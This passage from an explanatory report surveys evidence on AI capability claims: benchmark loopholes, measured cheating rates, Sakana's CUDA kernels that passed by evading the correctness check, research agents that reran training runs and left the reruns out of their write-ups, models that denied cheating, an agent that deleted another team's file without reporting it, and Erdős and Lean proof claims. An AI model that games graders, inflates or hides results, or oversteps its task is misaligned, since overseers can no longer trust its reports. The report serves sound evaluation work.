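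After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in the other four benchmarks (SWE-Bench Pro, AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld) were exploitable. BenchJack could find no more exploits in WebArena or OSWorld, though another attacker might, as happened after the repairs to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues offer designers of new benchmarks a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, including some about separating the agent from the grader. An earlier checklist by Zhu and colleagues also covers whether tasks are solvable and how developers report results. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading. They also used it to improve CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on known security holes, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

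The different kinds of flaw are easy to confuse. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found tests that correct solutions would fail, but even Wang and colleagues write that it found tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

### How often models cheat

A tester has to read the records of ordinary runs to find out how much models exploit such weaknesses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used a language model to search its old test records and had people confirm each successful case. Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. As NIST's *Background* explains, the measurement is wrong whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the testers wanted.

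| Benchmark | How the model cheated | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gamed the grader | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench | Gamed the grader | 4.8% |

These figures are all lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's o3 looked up later code in two successful runs, and o4-mini passed five tasks with patches that clearly wouldn't work as real fixes. Those five passes raised o4-mini's score by only one percentage point, much less than the errors from tests that check too little. CVE-Bench was more vulnerable because several models found the same loopholes in a few of its 15 tasks.

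Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but none succeeded. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, reported that agents tried to bypass the intended work in 13.8% of runs, even though its developers had reviewed the tests for loopholes. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, so testers can't rely on the models' own reports alone.

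These figures don't show whether cheating has become more frequent since CAISI's tests, because the tasks differ and some figures count attempts while others count successes. They do suggest that a low rate of cheating on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, particularly where agents have long tasks and more control over how their work is measured. One such agent, a research agent from Sakana AI, gamed its own grader.

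CAISI recommends reading the records of runs, closing loopholes and telling models clearly what they may do. Epoch AI already takes some of these precautions on SWE-bench Verified by blocking internet access and removing the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Even a perfect coding score wouldn't show how much time an agent saves a programmer, who has to explain the task, check the result and correct it. METR tested this directly in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers working on projects they knew well, in an experiment described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor with Claude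 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The measure was the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the experiment they believed it had cut it by 20%. Measured times showed that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

This is stronger evidence than a survey or a count of lines of code, because the developers chose the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. But the experiment covered a small group of experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, where AI may help least. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't help in this one. The more lasting finding may be that developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves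 them time.

Leading models at the time could already solve around half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR later wrote that the gap between the grader's judgments and the maintainers' made the slowdown slightly less surprising. Somebody still has to spend time on a patch that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

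METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest benefit. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks.

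## Agents that do research: Sakana's CUDA Engineer and later tests

AI companies also want agents to do AI research. A research agent tries out ideas, measures the results and often writes the report, so it may be the first to check its own claims. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI published striking results from such an agent and had to apologise within days.

### Kernels up to 100 times faster

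A GPU kernel is a small program that does one job on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Graphics processors are the chips used to train and run most AI models. A kernel's speedup is the old program's running time divided by the new one's, so a kernel with a speedup of 10 finishes in a tenth of the time.

Sakana's agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Clark describes three stages in *Import AI 401*. The agent first translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into CUDA. It then improved the kernels by evolutionary search, in which language models propose changes and the fastest versions survive. Finally, it combined ideas from the kernels it had collected. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

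Sakana also published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. An X user called main_horse timed one that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it was three times slower. The kernel seemed to pick up the right answer from memory, where the grader had just left the result of the PyTorch version. When main_horse ran the kernel before the PyTorch version, the kernel failed the check.

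Sakana confirmed the fault. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it wrote that the agent had exploited how the grader handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana thanked main_horse in a longer extract quoted in *AI CUDA Engineer*. The company apologised, made the grader more robust and promised to revise its paper and results. That September it published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking*, which introduces a stricter benchmark for such kernels.

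The bad kernel meant that readers could no longer tell from the published speedups whether a kernel was fast or had skipped the computation. Some of the other kernels may have been useful, and Clark still found some of the results impressive.

### Why skipping the work looks fastest

A sensible score for a kernel is

score = c × (old time ÷ new time)

where c is 1 if the kernel gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the check is broken, c is always 1. Suppose PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds (the times are invented):

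| Program | Time | Right answer? | Score with a working check | Score with a broken check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 3 ms | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Real improvement | 2 ms | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slow but correct kernel | 9 ms | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kernel that does almost nothing | 0.02 ms | No | 0 | 150 |

Calculations take time, which limits how high a kernel that does them can score. A kernel that does nothing takes almost no time, so if the correctness check is broken, it scores higher than any kernel that does the calculations.

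An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it keeps the proposals that score highest. If one proposal in 200 skips the work, and the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. The search will then select that proposal, even if nobody intended this and the language model doesn't understand what it has found.

A few such kernels can also dominate an average. If 95 out of 100 kernels have a real speedup of 1.2 and the other five score 150 by doing nothing, the mean speedup is 8.6, while the median is still 1.2.

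### Gains that disappear in other conditions

Even a grader that checks every answer can reward the wrong thing if it tests only a few cases. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improve kernels running on an Apple chip for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version, saw how fast it ran in several configurations (such as different input sizes), and kept it if the score improved. After the search, Gallego tested the winning version in one configuration not used in the scoring.

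In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original in the configurations used for the search. Sixteen of these gains, or 30%, did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers there, ten were slower than the original, and four ran at about the same speed. Gallego examined the code to find out why:

| Main cause | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the configurations in the search and slow in others | 9 |
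| Wrong code for a case that the search never tested | 2 |
| A method that suited only the data or sizes in the search | 3 |
| No room for improvement, because the hardware was already at its limit | 2 |

In one cryptographic task, all the configurations in the search used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for the rest. Its kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original in the search, but on degree 3 it was slower than the original, at 0.90 times its speed. On another task, Gemini's kernel achieved a 36.5-fold speedup but gave wrong answers in the held-out configuration because it used a wrong constant there.

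Gallego had not told the models to exploit the tests, and the instructions explicitly called for code that would work in general. But not all of the 30% were cases of cheating. The two kernels limited by the hardware were real improvements. Several others were only 3% to 8% slower than the original, and Gallego measured each kernel in the held-out configuration only once. Writing a fast path for a common case is also normal engineering, provided the user knows that other cases will be slower.

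In another respect, 30% is too low, because the instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels passed only because a model had written special code for that configuration. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the information, and the models didn't write such code without it. On one task, removing the information reduced GPT-5.5's held-out speedup from 2.31 to 0.68. A held-out test loses much of its value if the developer can guess or look up what it contains.

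Gallego also derives a limit on how much a search can inflate a score when it reuses the same tests. After k comparisons on N test cases, the limit is proportional to √(k/N), so a search that makes four times as many comparisons needs four times as many test cases to keep the same limit. This is the worst case, which assumes that a program can recognise which test case it is running and adjust its behaviour, so it can't predict how much a particular model will inflate its score.

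### The AI Scientist

The quality of research is harder to measure than speed. In 2024 Sakana introduced the AI Scientist, an agent that was supposed to carry out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Beel and colleagues (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*.

Beel and colleagues found that 42% of the agent's experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the others gave misleading results. The agent searched the literature badly and labelled well-known ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. Its papers cited a median of five sources. Some had missing figures, invented numbers or the placeholder heading "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper. They still considered the system a leap forward because it produced a complete manuscript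 for $6 to $15 with about three and a half hours of human work.

The second version no longer needed a human-written code template for each project. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its agent Zochi had been accepted at the main ACL conference that year, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

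These results are better than Beel and colleagues' work would suggest, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why acceptance is weak evidence. Agents can produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and announce only the successes, though Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions. Reviewers often have only a few hours and may not be experts on the question. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

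### Two questions without a published answer

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't remember or look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables has changed in character.

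Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and full internet access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU setups that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The researchers had to fix one bug in the harness, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

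The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing nearly impenetrable, although a few minor findings interested them. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failure to bad research decisions:

- The agents started with reasonable ideas, often close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small tests that could not have settled the matter. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
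- They asked AI reviewers for criticism and received much of what the human graders later said. Their own review subagent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. They mostly responded by adding caveats to the same findings.
- Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Both papers were longer than the conference allows, which would have disqualified them before review.

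The graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Bias could easily explain a narrow rejection, but it is less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. A more serious limit is that two papers are too few to give a success rate, and both came from work that people had already brought to a good result. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, led to nearly all the same mistakes, so OpenClaw probably wasn't the main cause.

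### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, replaces the opinion of graders with a measurement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. If B is the baseline score, H the score with SDPO and A the score with the agent's method, the agent's result is

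share of the human gain = (A − B) ÷ (H − B)

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, so Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only improvements within the rules. This lowered the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is hardly distinguishable from no improvement.

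Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the better results. Training involves chance, so repeated runs of a useless method will sometimes beat the baseline. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method hasn't improved.

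Records from both models show that the models knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but either way the researchers had to check every result.

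The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, probably because their more recent training data included the SDPO paper. This makes their scores hard to interpret. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and then claimed that its main novelty was a change that contributed little.

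Astra's score is therefore mostly evidence that it could remember and apply a method, which is useful but isn't what the test was meant to measure. Neither of the newer models matched the original paper's score despite knowing the answer, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Agents evidently still had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one method, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO with the same resources. A score of 15% means the agent fell far short of a published success, but it may be weak evidence of how the agent compares with an average researcher.

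### The agent's report as a claim

The two tests of 2026 gave different results on how honest research agents are. Kirgis and colleagues read the records and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. But in Epoch AI's test, both models inflated their scores.

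The tasks may explain part of this. Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, and repeated runs could raise their result. Kirgis's agents had to satisfy reviewers, and a paper could report a negative result. Even so, their final reports gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer. The models also differed and there were few runs, so we can't tell which factor mattered most.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in the AISI tests would not admit to cheating. Asking the agent is therefore not enough. Anyone checking an agent's report needs the records of its runs, including those the report leaves out.

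*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that do some or all of the work of research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that a checker needs to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that a result was new. With the code alone, an outsider can often test whether a program works, as main_horse did, but can't find out how many other runs the agent tried first.

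### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for many models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. These rates come from the tracker and from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Cheating rate |
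|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating covers an agent that oversteps its authority to reach a goal, as well as one that games the grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

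Small differences between the rates mean little. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and the two Claude models. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between these three models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for a single scenario to explain.

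Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private and says it pays for the public tests itself. It has some stake in the industry because it also sells private tests to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it didn't make the models it is testing.

A research team can't tell from these rates how far to trust a particular report. The scenarios are mostly shorter and simpler than a week of research, and an agent can oversell a result without breaking any rule. The rates are also for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, so they don't apply to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the older models that misreported their results to Epoch AI.

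### OpenAI's figures for its own research

OpenAI has much more data on research agents than any outsider, because its staff use them every day. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

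A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), gives more specific figures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But they failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

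OpenAI's numbers and the outside tests measure different things:

| Source | Task | Who judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours from its own staff | OpenAI | 46% completed without help |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open research questions, six days each | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |
| Owen and Bye | Inventing a training method | Epoch AI, by measuring the gain | 15% of the human gain at best |

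OpenAI's figure comes from real work, which makes it more relevant to OpenAI's research than an artificial test. But OpenAI measured its own agents and has an interest in the result. Its researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate can rise without any change in the models if the researchers learn what the agents are good at. It can also stay flat while the models improve, because the researchers may start assigning harder tasks.

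An agent that completes nearly half of such tasks may still rarely complete a whole project. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish it about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Real projects allow second attempts, and a researcher can repair a failed step, so this isn't a forecast. But the calculation shows why an "intern" working under direction can be very useful while an agent left alone for six days produces a paper that its graders reject.

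The low success rate on inference code also limits what can be concluded from Kirgis and colleagues' findings. Their agents did all the engineering for two academic papers, but that code only had to produce the experiments. Code that serves millions of users also has to be fast and reliable, and OpenAI's agents usually failed when working on it.

All these numbers may soon be out of date. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

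## Erdős problems: a withdrawn claim and later proofs

Usually only experts can judge whether an agent has done good research. Mathematics is partly an exception, because a computer can check a proof written in the right form. But the check doesn't show whether somebody had already found the proof, which was the problem with a claim an OpenAI executive made in October 2025.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

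Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions during the 20th century. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them in an online database and marks each one as open or solved.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the first claim was modest. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote about ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports, and Weil deleted his post.

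Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" in his database means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers, so it had found solutions to open problems in the sense of locating them, not working them out. Weil, however, described the problems as "previously unsolved", which ruled out that meaning and made his statement false.

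Sellke and his colleague Sawhney, who ran the model, knew it was searching for existing solutions. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they describe giving it a link to a problem, or a screenshot, and telling it to search the internet for a solution even though the website listed the problem as open. Problem 1043, a question about polynomials from 1958, had been solved by 1961. The answer was in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. The answer to problem 515 followed from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. An ordinary search would probably have missed both answers, so finding them was useful and quite difficult.

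A model can also reproduce a known proof without citing it. The same report describes how two researchers, Guruswami and Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half of the answer, and they proved the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was identical to his. When they asked again in a fresh conversation, GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper.

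### The proofs of 2026

The first results of 2026 were mixed. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's model on 700 problems marked open in Bloom's database and had experts judge the answers. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 13 problems were settled. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and five solutions seemed to be new.

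In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on the result within weeks.

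Bloom, who had objected to Weil's claim, was persuaded by this one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the AI solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems as a watershed. They add that many of the other Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

Progress then became much faster. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. This count is better evidence than a list of announcements because it starts from the problems mathematicians discuss rather than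 those a company has solved. It doesn't measure how much the models did alone, since some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Their conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i on such a polynomial f is

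Inf_i(f) = average over all inputs x of (f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped))²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if f has degree d and variance v, at least one bit has an influence no smaller than some fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

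The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and simplifying the polynomial until its value hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes few steps for most inputs, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

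The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in the autumn of 2026, on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he hasn't yet understood the proof himself, but he believes it because the proof checker Lean accepted it and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

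Aaronson had reason to care about both. In 2019 he wrote about a proof of the same conjecture by two mathematicians, who then retracted it because a reader found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as he recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. Lean would not have accepted a proof that rested on a false lemma.

The theorem rules out only a kind of quantum speedup that Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. Some people still misunderstood it, including a computer scientist who told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

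### What Lean checks

For their benchmark of open Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean in four steps:

1. People write the conjecture in Lean's language, using definitions from its mathematical library, or review a translation that a program has made.
2. The agent writes a proof of the conjecture, or of its opposite, in the same language. It works in a separate environment without network access.
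3. A second program, Comparator, checks that the agent has proved exactly this statement. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed any definition the statement depends on, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. Lean's kernel, the core of the program, checks every step of the proof again from the beginning.

The third step is necessary because Lean lets a writer leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the result. Both are useful in unfinished work, but a proof that contains either one does not establish the result. Changes the agent makes to its own copy of Lean do not affect Comparator, because only the text of the proof leaves the agent's environment. This prevents the kind of trick that Sakana's CUDA Engineer used.

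A proof that passes is correct as long as the kernel, Comparator and the protected environment they run in have no serious bugs, so nobody has to trust the agent or the company behind it.

### The right theorem

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, but forgets to include the condition on p + 2. The formal statement is then only that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since antiquity, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

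One Erdős problem that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss uses the word "density", which can mean three things. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under the third.

The hardest case so far is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Existence is half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee compared the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It also compared the formal proof with the informal account.

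In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues writes that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a little too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

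How much work this takes depends on the subject. OpenAI's October release included a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. About 42% of the results in that release had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

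### New results and old ideas

A correct proof of the right theorem may still not be new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. The proof for one of them, problem 397, was valid, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the same problem had appeared on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

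The only way to check whether a solution has already been published is to search the literature, and no search is complete. After the events of October 2025, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting reports of failed searches on the database's website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution probably hasn't been published.

A new result can also rest heavily on older ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need time to tell this from a significant new idea. PSI names earlier mathematicians whose ideas its proof builds on, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, but the committee found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission didn't properly credit the work its construction rests on. Reliance on earlier work affects how much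 of the achievement belongs to the AI, though not whether the theorem is true.

### The problems that the models didn't solve

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The companies also often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release. He assumed that OpenAI had tried it, but he couldn't know.

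OpenAI did give a total for that release. Leech and colleagues report that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions, which makes about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000, which is still cheap for a research result.

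The benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom measures a success rate under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

This figure and the 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems solved in six months measure different things. Bloom picked from the problems that earlier AI systems had left unsolved. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be much harder than finding the argument if Lean's library lacks the results the proof needs. The proofs of October and November came from companies that could use unreleased models and spend far more on a single problem.

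Failed attempts don't weaken a proof, but the success rate matters to a mathematician who wants to know whether a model is likely to solve a particular problem.

### Proofs, browsers and freelance jobs

A proof covers every case, whereas even Regehr's overnight tests could not rule out further errors in the C compiler. Anyone with the proof file can also check it again on their own computer.

This works because someone can state in advance, in a few lines, exactly what counts as success. Nobody has such a statement for a browser that displays the web properly, let alone for what a freelance client wants. In principle people can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but they would first have to write the specification, and a mistake in it would cause the same problem as stating a theorem too weakly.

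Even in mathematics, checking takes a lot of work without a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems. Each submission had two or three referees. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can construct long, original arguments on questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They are weaker evidence of what these systems can do without a reliable checker. A system that can test its attempts can discard thousands of bad ones and keep the one that works, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not check their work this way. People also chose the problems, and choosing a good question is a large part of research.

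In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical applications of the October results. He expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas in the papers, which will take much longer than checking the proofs.

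## What made the claims hard to check

Some checks in the earlier cases were quick and cheap. A programmer found within two days that Cursor's browser didn't compile, and Qingze Hu spent $73.50 to repeat part of a Pokémon run. Other claims stayed uncertain for months because outsiders lacked something they needed to test them. In the table, "too high" means a claim or score made the system look better than it was.

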